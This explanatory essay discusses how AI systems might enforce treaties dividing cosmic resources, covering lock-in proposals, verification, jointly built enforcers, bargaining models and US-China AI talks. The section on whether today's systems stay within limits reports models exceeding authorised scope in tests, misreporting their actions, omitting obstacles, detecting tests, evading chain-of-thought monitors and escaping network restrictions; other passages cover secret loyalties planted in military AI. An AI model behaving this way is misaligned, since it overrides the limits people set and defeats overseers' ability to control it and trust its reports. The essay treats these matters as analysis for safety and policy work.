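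These safeguards are plausible because they don't require anyone to restrain a party that is already dominant. Engineers can refuse to build a system that obeys only the president, and officials can refuse to buy it, while the president still needs them. But people would have to recognise a violation early, when each step might look like an ordinary purchase of better equipment. A clear rule, such as a ban on any military system that answers to one person alone, would help them act together for the same reason the Declaration of Rights did.

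The safeguards also protect citizens better than foreigners. An AI army that refused to help an American president stage a coup would protect Americans' star credits from him. But it might still obey a lawful order from Congress to seize another country's stars, unless its rules also forbade that.

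## How could AI systems enforce a settlement?

One way to stop an AI army from seizing another country's stars is to write the division of the stars into the rules the army follows. A government that wanted more than its share could then not use its army to take it, so premise (2), the prediction that parties able to take more will do so, would not apply to that government.

### Terms that outlast their authors

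Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could hold a settlement in place. They argue that AGI would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They say little about whether anyone would build such institutions. Their argument assumes AI systems that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but it doesn't assume superintelligence.

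A written treaty leaves much for later readers to interpret. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest also storing a mind, either a digital emulation of a human brain or an AI system built to understand the terms. Suppose a treaty gives everyone an equal number of stars, and a thousand years later people learn to draw energy from black holes, which the treaty doesn't mention. The parties could start up a copy of the original mind, explain the discovery and ask how the treaty applies. Digital error correction, which stores spare information so that computers can find and repair damage, would keep the stored mind unchanged. With copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction could eliminate them all.

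Somebody also has to carry out the terms. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and they eventually die and are replaced. AI systems could do all of an institution's work and would not age, but they would have to keep learning about the world, and what they learned might gradually change their goals. Error correction can't prevent this, because the goals would change while the computer was working properly.

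The three propose several precautions. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order and take a majority vote. Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. If some argument kept changing the systems' judgement, the institution could stop them from considering it, or halt work in philosophy and technology altogether.

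All this assumes that someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that an institution with no serious rivals would face an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be enough for its purposes, and it could spend as much as it liked on testing them and inspecting their internal computations. If nobody solves even this version in time, they think misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. Power-tracking shares would then be worth no more than impartial ones.

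The last part of their argument is about whether the institution could be overthrown. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. An institution that already dominated the world would have no such enemies, unless it met aliens. It would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming powerful enough to compete with it, or escaping to parts of space it did not control. Even if it had to watch everyone individually, it could afford to. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour, and the price of computing had been falling for decades.

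Three researchers writing for Forethought see solid arguments that AI systems could preserve a settlement's terms and prevent disruption, but they are less certain that the systems would stay faithful to those terms. Leaving aside interference from aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

However, the argument about disruption starts from an institution that already dominates everyone. Rivals dividing space would have to create that institution while each still had its own forces. The three cover this case only by supposing that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up.

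### An AI constitution, step by step

In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill turns the argument into a procedure. He imagines a dominant power, such as a country, a company or a world government, that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It would take four steps:

1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
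3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places.
4. Reload the original to check that the AGIs doing the enforcing keep the same goals as they learn.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

The procedure depends heavily on the original AGI. If its designers gave it a slightly wrong goal in step 1, step 4 would preserve the error, because that step compares every later system with the original. Step 2 has to cover every armed machine, including any that people build later, so the AGI must also watch for attempts to build disloyal ones.

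Two countries could follow the same steps with a treaty. They would also need to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI system in both countries was aligned with the treaty, since one hidden army might be enough to break it. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AGI's goals from its weights. He adds that such treaties need not last forever, and that both sides would probably want some to avoid the waste of war or economic conflict.

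Verification like this could solve the commitment problem in the earlier five-period example, where B will choose peace only if it is more than 92 per cent sure that A will keep to an equal division. Inspecting A's army might give B that assurance, though A's word alone would not. The inspection wouldn't have to be perfect, since B would do slightly better with the treaty if it were 95 per cent sure.

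### Growing in step

MacAskill's treaty requires each side to let the other examine its most important weapons. Forethought's 2026 essay on early agreements discusses four mechanisms that great powers could use separately or together. Under the simplest, which demands less than MacAskill's treaty, the parties agree to grow in proportion, so each keeps roughly its initial share of power. If one grows too fast or grabs extra resources, the other retaliates.

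According to Forethought, this requires that each party can observe the other's resources and military capabilities, that no single violation is decisive, and that both parties care enough about future cooperation. For example, suppose each party gets 50 units a year while both keep the deal. A party that cheats gets 70 units that year but only 40 a year afterwards, because the other retaliates. If both value each year at 90 per cent of the one before, keeping the deal is worth 500 units in total and cheating is worth 430. Cheating would be worth more only if they valued each year at less than two thirds of the one before.

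They don't need to catch every violation either. With the same numbers, a party that cheated every year until the other party noticed would gain nothing if the other had at least a 22 per cent chance of noticing each year.

Cheating is much harder to deter if one violation can be decisive. Suppose a secret weapons programme would give its builder all 100 units every year if it succeeded, and 40 a year if the other party found it in time. The programme is worth trying unless the other party has at least an 83 per cent chance of finding it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could check each other's missiles with satellites and, under later treaties, on-site inspections. But Forethought concedes that the technologies needed for a decisive strategic advantage might be relatively easy to build up in secret.

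AI could make inspections more acceptable. Fearon explained that governments hide weapons partly because showing them to a rival could make them useless. Forethought suggests that AI could verify compliance without revealing compromising information. For example, an AI inspector might examine an entire arsenal, report only whether the arsenal broke the treaty, and then erase its memory. This would help with weapons the inspector could see, but not with a laboratory hidden from it.

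The parties can also make a decisive violation harder by staying vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons for this reason. Forethought points to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", as an AI version of this idea. If each side can disable the other's most advanced systems, a party would need a much larger lead for breaking the deal to be worthwhile.

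Patience helps sustain a settlement only while power stays balanced. If one party is about to pull ahead, the other has more reason to fight now the more it cares about the future, as Tingley's experiment suggested. Retaliation between galaxies would also arrive millions of years after a violation.

### Machines that punish their owners

A country could make its promises more believable by building self-commitment devices, and Forethought describes two kinds. One retaliates against a rival's violation even when retaliating no longer benefits its owner. It is somewhat like the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for launching nuclear missiles, but able to match its response to the size of the violation. The other damages its own country if that country breaks the treaty.

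In the five-period example, A gains 110 units by breaking an equal division once it has grown stronger. A device that destroyed 120 units of A's resources in response would make this a net loss. But the device might go off by mistake during the treaty. An equal division is worth only 10 units more to A than an immediate war, so A should refuse to install the device if the chance of such a mistake is more than about 8 per cent.

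B would have to verify that the device exists, that it would recognise a violation, and that A has no secret way of turning it off. Forethought says this approach has the same weakness as balanced growth, "one layer removed". Even if the device could spot A's violations very well, B might be unable to tell that it did. A device that B couldn't check wouldn't reassure B, who might reasonably suspect that it was a weapon.

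### A jointly built enforcer

The parties could build an enforcer together instead of inspecting each other's devices. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military strong enough to deter either from breaking their deal, controlled by AI systems bound to enforce it. Historically, any world police force powerful enough to matter would have been worth capturing, but Forethought replies that the two countries would design the AI systems jointly, so the systems' motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

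One advantage of joint design is that each country's engineers would see how the systems worked before the systems were armed. But each country would have to check the training data, software and hardware for secret loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned that insiders could plant these in military AI. The country that was better at hiding them would gain the most from the project. Both would have to keep checking after the systems began enforcing the settlement, since someone could still try to corrupt them.

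The enforcer does not need to be stronger than everyone else if the victim can fight too. In the bargaining model, A has no reason to overturn an equal division when its chance of winning is 60 per cent or less. If A would beat B 80 per cent of the time, the enforcer only needs to be strong enough to lower that to 60 per cent by joining B's side. A force that size might be unable to conquer A and B together, so it would be less dangerous if it went wrong.

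People with no weapons would need much more. C, the unarmed party in the earlier example, would have to rely entirely on the enforcer if A and B agreed to split C's share. An enforcer that could stop both of them could probably also rule them. It would then resemble the organisation Williams imagined, which could face down any state but answered to nobody.

### Merging the powers

Countries can also make conflict less attractive by giving up their self-sufficiency. Members of what became the European Union gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Forethought suggests that great powers could centralise overlapping functions in the same way, and cites a 2025 proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for great powers to develop frontier AI jointly.

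Building all of the most advanced AI systems in one shared project would address the source of the problem better than retaliation does, because neither party could pull ahead by improving its own systems. Basu's distinction between democracies and treaties supports this approach too, since the parties would get much of their power from an institution that also limited it.

Each party would have to verify that the other had closed its own projects. A government that secretly kept one going could copy everything it learned from the joint project and add its own discoveries. The country that hosted the shared facilities could also seize them. Spreading them across both countries would help if neither half could work without the other. Merging would not help outsiders, who would face one combined power instead of two rivals they could play off against each other.

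Forethought is unsure whether these mechanisms would make a great-power deal possible, but is "more hopeful than not". One reason for doubt is that people would have to rely on them before anyone had tested them properly, and leaders might find them too strange to trust. A deal with an expiry date would put less at stake, but the parties would reopen the terms when it expired, and one of them might be stronger by then.

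### What small failure rates add up to

Keeping a settlement in place over cosmic timescales requires extraordinary reliability. If it has the same chance *k* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *k*)ⁿ, and it will last about 1/*k* years on average.

| Chance of collapse each year | Average life | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
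|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | almost zero | almost zero |
| 1 in a million | a million years | 37% | almost zero |
| 1 in a billion | a billion years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in a trillion | a trillion years | more than 99.9% | 99.9% |

A settlement with a one-in-a-million risk of collapse each year would be far more durable than any government in history. But light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, so the settlement would have about an 8 per cent chance of still existing when the first ships arrived there. It would almost certainly be gone long before the Sun made Earth uninhabitable, in a billion years or two. Life in space might continue for trillions of years after that.

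Backups can greatly reduce the risk if they fail independently. If three enforcers each have a one-in-100 chance of failing in a given year, and any survivor can repair the others, all three will fail together about once in a million years. But if they also share a flaw that has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of disabling them all, the settlement will last only about 10,000 years on average. Adding more copies with the same flaw would barely change this.

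The best reply is that the risk could fall over time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution can start with enough stability for a few decades and use that time to invest in more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", giving the example of leaders who secure their power for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. If the periods keep doubling and each carries a 10 per cent risk of collapse, the institution has about a 17 per cent chance of lasting 1.3 million years and a 6 per cent chance of lasting 1.3 billion. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, it has about an 81 per cent chance of never collapsing.

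A constant failure rate is therefore a warning rather than a prediction, but it is hard to know whether the real rate would fall, because nobody can test a system for a million years first. Space settlement could also increase the number of systems that might fail. If each of 100 billion star systems had its own AI guard with a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of failing, about 100 guards would fail every year. Neighbouring guards might be unable to step in, because the distances that protect a star system from conquest would also protect a corrupted guard.

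Some settlements don't need enforcement for nearly as long. If distance will protect owners once they control their stars, an AI enforcer mainly has to maintain an equal division until then. If its risk of failing were one in 1,000 each year, it would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. But owners who stayed on Earth and relied on others to send them the proceeds would need the enforcer for as long as they wanted to be paid.

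### Do today's systems stay within their limits?

An AI enforcer would have to stay within its authority and report honestly what it had done. Developers already test for both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the model's safety testing, has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and evading monitors.

The results for recent models are discouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks that limited which targets it could act against. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed unsanctioned attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute had tested less. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. The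 institute cautioned that the tests did not include OpenAI's standard safeguards, and that Astra might have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes an earlier OpenAI report as saying that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's own tests caught the problem before release, which is somewhat reassuring.

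Some of the failures happened outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use. According to Eastern Eye, OpenAI said that more than 1,000 agents were involved. That scale is worrying for schemes that rely on several AI systems to check each other or to vote, which fail if many of the systems go wrong together.

More recent evidence on monitoring is no more encouraging. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning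 a model writes out before acting. Thezvi thinks such monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage if they also saw the model's actions, but would soon have little value where it mattered most.

OpenAI did not build any of these models to enforce treaties, and we can't infer how often a purpose-built enforcer would fail from rates in tests designed to expose failures. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also assumed that the builders would have plenty of time and money. But they were least sure that AI systems would stay faithful, and the 2026 evidence adds to that doubt. Their precautions rely heavily on testing, and a model that detects a test can behave well until it ends. They expected the testers to be at least as capable as the system being tested, which would help. They also hoped to inspect the system's computations directly, but nobody can yet do this reliably enough to let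 a rival's AI system guard half the galaxies.

Outside inspection has begun. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four independent evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on what they need. A treaty would require similar inspections, but they would be much harder to arrange. OpenAI chose to invite its assessors, whereas China would have to admit inspectors acting for the United States to its military AI projects, and the United States would have to admit inspectors acting for China to its own.

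### Who can switch the enforcer off?

The safeguards that protect people from today's AI systems would be a problem in an AI system that enforced a treaty. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a description of its safety measures. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on it, a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company now has a control room that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order.

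A control room like this makes sense for a company's own models. But if A could shut down a treaty's enforcer in 35 seconds, A could then break the treaty. If nobody could shut it down, a faulty enforcer might rule everyone. The parties could require both A and B to agree before the enforcer stopped, but then a party that benefited from a fault could refuse. Letting either party stop it would prevent this, but would again allow A to cheat.

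A sensible compromise might let either party pause the enforcer briefly, while leaving each with enough forces to defend itself during the pause. This would work only while power was roughly balanced. Once the parties had disarmed, or one had fallen far behind, even a short pause would be too dangerous for the weaker party.

### Permanent mistakes and unjust terms

An AGI that enforced a settlement perfectly could still do terrible harm if the settlement contained a mistake. Suppose the parties give equal shares to everyone alive in 2040 and later realise they should have included people not yet born, or digital minds that can suffer. If the AGI's only goal is to enforce the original terms, it will treat any correction as a violation. An institution that stopped its AI systems from considering disturbing arguments might never discover the mistake.

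Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making an institution resistant to all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is a good reply, but it weakens the protection. If a majority could change the shares, a strong party could bribe or threaten enough voters to increase its own. If every change needed everyone's consent, the people who benefited from a mistake could block its correction. The parties might protect certain things more strongly than the rest, such as a minimum share for each person, but they would still have to decide now what deserves that protection.

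None of these mechanisms depends on the terms being fair. An AI system that could uphold equal shares could also uphold a treaty giving one country 90 per cent of the stars, or a dictator's claim to all of them. According to Forethought, the goals an institution could preserve include making decisions democratically, paying reverence to a particular religion, and always doing what some particular group of people would have wanted.

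MacAskill observes that a dictator with AGI could design the population to support the regime, and so would not need to watch them for signs of rebellion. Williams thought that people's acceptance of power does not justify it if that same power produced the acceptance, and this would be a clear case.

Under AI enforcement, a power-tracking share would also reflect a party's power at the time of the settlement, even if that power later changed. Without an enforcer, a party that got 90 per cent of the stars because it was strong would face pressure to renegotiate when it became weak, as Buchanan predicted. An AI enforcer could let it keep that share even after it lost its army, its industry and all its allies.

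## Why would the strong accept impartial terms?

Somebody has to build an AI enforcer and give it authority before it can hold anyone to equal shares. Most of the governments and companies able to do that could take more than an equal share without it. Forethought's 2026 essay on early agreements gives them a selfish reason to agree, since a power unsure of winning may prefer a guaranteed half to a chance of everything.

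### Insurance against losing

In Forethought's example of the United States and China, if they make no deal, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. If each has an even chance of winning, each would get about 5,000 units on average, the same as under an equal split.

Forethought assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility. This means that multiplying a power's resources by ten always adds the same amount of value, whether it goes from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale 1 unit has a value of 0, 100 units have a value of 2 and 10,000 have a value of 4. If *p* is the American chance of winning, the gamble is worth

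4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

to the United States. At even odds that is 2, the value of a certain 100 units. Each power should therefore accept any guaranteed share above 100 units, and an equal split offers fifty times that.

The same calculation shows how uneven the odds can be before one side refuses an equal split. The value of 5,000 units is log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.7. If the United States has a chance *p* of winning, it prefers the split as long as 4*p* is less than 3.7, so *p* must be below about 0.92. China's chance is 1 − *p*, so it prefers the split as long as *p* is above about 0.08. Even a power with a 90 per cent chance of winning would rather have half for certain, because losing would leave it with a ten-thousandth of what it would have if it won.

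A bigger prize widens this range. With a trillion units at stake instead of 10,000, a power would accept half unless its chance of winning was above about 97 per cent. Under logarithmic utility, a bigger prize makes sharing more attractive because the loser ends up further behind, whereas in the bargaining model of war it made fighting more attractive because the costs of fighting mattered less.

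### When twice as much is worth twice as much

The gain vanishes if the parties value resources linearly, so that 10,000 units are worth twice as much as 5,000. The gamble is then worth its average,

10,000*p* + 1(1 − *p*)

which is 5,000.5 at even odds. An equal split gives half a unit less, because the loser's single unit comes on top of the winner's 10,000. At any other odds, a linear power would demand almost exactly its power-tracking share.

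Linear powers can still gain by avoiding the losses a contest would cause. If the contest destroyed a tenth of the prize, both would accept an equal split when *p* was between about 0.44 and 0.56, a much narrower range than 0.08 to 0.92.

Impartial terms can be hard to secure even if only one party has linear utility. Suppose the odds are even, China has logarithmic utility and the United States has linear utility. China would settle for just over 100 units, while the United States would refuse anything below about 5,000. The United States could hold out for as much as 9,900 only because it minds losing less.

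It is hard to say which assumption fits real leaders better. Some selfish wants, such as food, are soon satisfied, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that others can be linear. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. The essay adds that very rich people have already satisfied the wants that diminish quickly, so their remaining wants may be linear. Leaders may therefore be easier to satisfy with a fixed share now than after AI has made them enormously wealthy.

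### Why the opportunity shrinks

The table again assumes logarithmic utility and shows what happens as one side becomes more likely to win. The last column gives the units left over after each side receives the least it would accept.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the other side accepts | Units left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
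| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

If the stronger side has a 95 per cent chance of winning, some deals are still better for both sides than the gamble, but an equal split is no longer one of them. A side that is certain to win has no risk to insure against.

Forethought proves that waiting reduces the number of units left over on average, whatever the odds are now, even though the weaker side might hope its chances will improve. Suppose the favourite's chance is 80 per cent, which leaves 8,409 units, and news next year will move it to 70 or 90 per cent with equal probability. A fall to 70 would leave 9,353 units and a rise to 90 would leave 6,016, for an average of 7,685. The average is below 8,409 because more units are lost when the odds become more lopsided than are gained when they become more even.

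The favourite may still want to wait. If the two sides always divide the leftover units equally, the favourite gets about 5,790 units by agreeing today. If it waits, it will get about 5,310 or 6,990, a gamble it values at about 6,090. The weaker side would get 4,210 today but values waiting at only 3,760. It could therefore offer the favourite 6,150 units to sign now, and both would be better off. Unless the odds are nearly even, an early agreement that benefits both sides may well give them unequal shares.

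These calculations explain why a power would sign a deal, but they don't explain why it would keep the deal after winning, when it knows it no longer needs insurance. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that history is full of powerful parties breaking earlier deals. An enforcer would have to be working before either side knew it would win.

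### People outside the deal

An equal split between the United States and China is not impartial towards the nearly four fifths of the world's people who live in neither country. A country that cannot win gets almost nothing whichever power wins, so it has no chance of victory to trade for a guaranteed share.

About 4 per cent of people live in the United States and 17 per cent in China, so an equal division among everyone alive would give the two countries about 400 and 1,700 units. With logarithmic utility and even odds, both would prefer this to a gamble worth 100 units to each. Both would still prefer it at other odds, as long as the American chance of winning was between about 0.19 and 0.65. But they would get 5,000 each by dividing everything between themselves, and nobody they left out could punish them for it.

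Forethought compares early deals to choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance, where people don't know what position in society they will occupy. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that rational people behind a complete veil would choose the arrangement that maximised a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Forethought acknowledges that the veil is only partial in early deals. American negotiators don't know whether their country will win, but they know they aren't negotiating for Bangladesh or for people born in 3000.

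Outsiders might benefit indirectly from a future with two powers instead of one. Forethought argues that people could then compare different systems, and that a single ruler could impose narrow values on everyone and give them no way to leave. Two powers are therefore better for outsiders than a single dictatorship, provided people can move between them, but outsiders still get no share of their own.

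### Deciding too early

The uncertainty that makes these deals attractive also makes them dangerous. Forethought compares the parties to children, whom we don't allow to marry or take on debt because they may not understand what they are giving up. The parties might later realise that they reasoned badly even given what they knew at the time, for example by greatly underestimating what they could do with a galaxy. This is different from losing a fair bet, because everyone who bets knows they could lose.

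One safeguard would be a clause cancelling the deal if an agreed future AI model judged that the parties had misunderstood it, and another would be a cap on how much anyone can commit. Forethought suggests limiting individuals to perhaps 10 per cent of their eventual claims, and a similar limit could work for states. Suppose the United States and China share only a tenth of the 10,000 units equally and leave the rest to the winner, so that the winner gets 9,500 and the loser 500. With logarithmic utility and even odds, each would value this deal at about 2,180 certain units, compared with 100 for the original gamble. Even a power with a 99 per cent chance of winning would accept it. A strong party is thus much more likely to accept a guaranteed minimum than equality, although the winner still takes the other nine tenths of the resources.

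The parties could also renegotiate in stages. Forethought suggests that the first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. It cites the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the treaty in 1959, banning military activity in Antarctica and putting existing territorial claims on hold. The treaty also allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

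Nineteen states signed a convention on Antarctic mining in 1988, but France and Australia turned against it and no state ratified it. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty's members agreed to ban mining instead. This is encouraging evidence that countries can leave a difficult question open for decades without a scramble. But they postponed dividing Antarctica rather than dividing it equally, and nobody could have used its minerals to dominate the world.

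The drawback of renegotiation is that the new terms will reflect how strong each side has become. Suppose the two powers start with equal shares, and by the time of the review one of them has a 90 per cent chance of winning a contest for the remaining 10,000 units. If each gets what its chance in the contest is worth to it and they divide the leftover units equally, the stronger one will get about 6,990 and the weaker one 3,010. Before either knows which it will be, this prospect is worth about as much to each as 4,590 guaranteed units, not much less than the 5,000 from a permanent equal split. If the stronger side's chance is 99 per cent, the prospect is worth about 2,050. If one side is certain to win by then, the other gets almost nothing, and the staged deal protects it no better than the original gamble. Forethought also warns that both might race for a strong position before the review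 and wreck the first deal. A permanent minimum for each side, with the rest open to review, would give them less to race for.

### Moral motives

Powerful people might also accept impartial terms because they think it would be wrong not to. Most people care at least a little about others, and once they are rich enough, they may value giving away another unit of resources more than spending it on themselves. Forethought takes this argument seriously but doubts that such concern will lead people to use most resources altruistically. One reason is that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the roughly $800 billion that their $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

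If the winner of the 10,000 units were equally generous, everyone else would get 600. That would be far short of an impartial share, though it could make outsiders enormously rich by today's standards. A leader with logarithmic utility would also lose little by being generous. On the scale used earlier, going from everything to half lowers the leader's utility by 0.3, while giving away a tenth lowers it by less than 0.05. So even a leader with a weak conscience could be moved to give something to people with no power.

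A strong conscience may not lead to equal shares. Someone who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible might think most owners would waste their galaxies, and so try to control all of them. Such a person values resources linearly, which makes them harder to persuade to accept half. A leader who is unsure which moral view is correct has more reason to share, because a future with many owners depends less on any one set of values being right.

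### Yudkowsky on fighting over the start

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, gave a different reason for treating people equally in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which was to avoid giving them a motive to fight over such an AI's "initial dynamic", the process it starts from. He proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would take account of everyone, not only its programmers or their country.

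If an AI will serve whoever builds it, every group has a reason to build it first or to capture the project that does. Building it first brings no special advantage if everyone expects the AI to give all people equal weight regardless of who builds it. Giving the programmers extra weight would restore the motive, because other groups could then gain by replacing them.

However, anyone who captured the project could change the weights. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore does most to reassure people who would fight only because they feared what someone else's AI would do to them. Hobbes called this motive safety and distinguished it from gain. A group that wants everything can still gain by seizing the AI and rewriting its goals, unless someone can stop them.

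His argument also gives the strong little reason to include people who can't fight, since leaving them out wouldn't start a war. One could reply that before such an AI exists, few people can be sure they won't be left out. An American general or engineer might reasonably worry that a small group would take control and exclude them too. If so, a rule that includes everyone is safer for them than any list of favoured groups. This gives many people inside powerful countries a reason to support equal treatment, but only until they learn who will be in control.

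An AI that gave everyone's wishes equal weight would not necessarily give everyone equal shares. It might conclude that people, on reflection, would rather divide the stars by need, or not divide them at all.

### What the United States and China are discussing

None of the talks announced between the United States and China since September 2026 is about sharing the resources that advanced AI might make available. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the talks left out American controls on chip exports. Later that week, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*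 (2026), they promised an incident channel and an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". "Benefits" could include resources, but neither government has said that it does.

The agenda remained narrow in November. Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next round of talks was due on 27 November,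 according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Meanwhile, each country is trying to improve its own odds. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China threatened countermeasures. Trump told reporters afterwards that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

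If Trump means that the winner will take everything, Forethought's example suggests that he should want a deal unless he is almost certain of winning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks this makes cooperation harder, but in Forethought's example it should make a deal more valuable. Each side could put its own chance of winning at 90 per cent and still prefer half of the resources to the gamble. But leaders may not think of AI as a gamble over future resources at all, and those who do may not trust their rival to keep the deal.

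The incident channel could give the two governments some practice at building that trust. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to disclose to each other. A treaty on the stars would require far more, because each side would have to let the other check that it wasn't secretly building the means to take everything.
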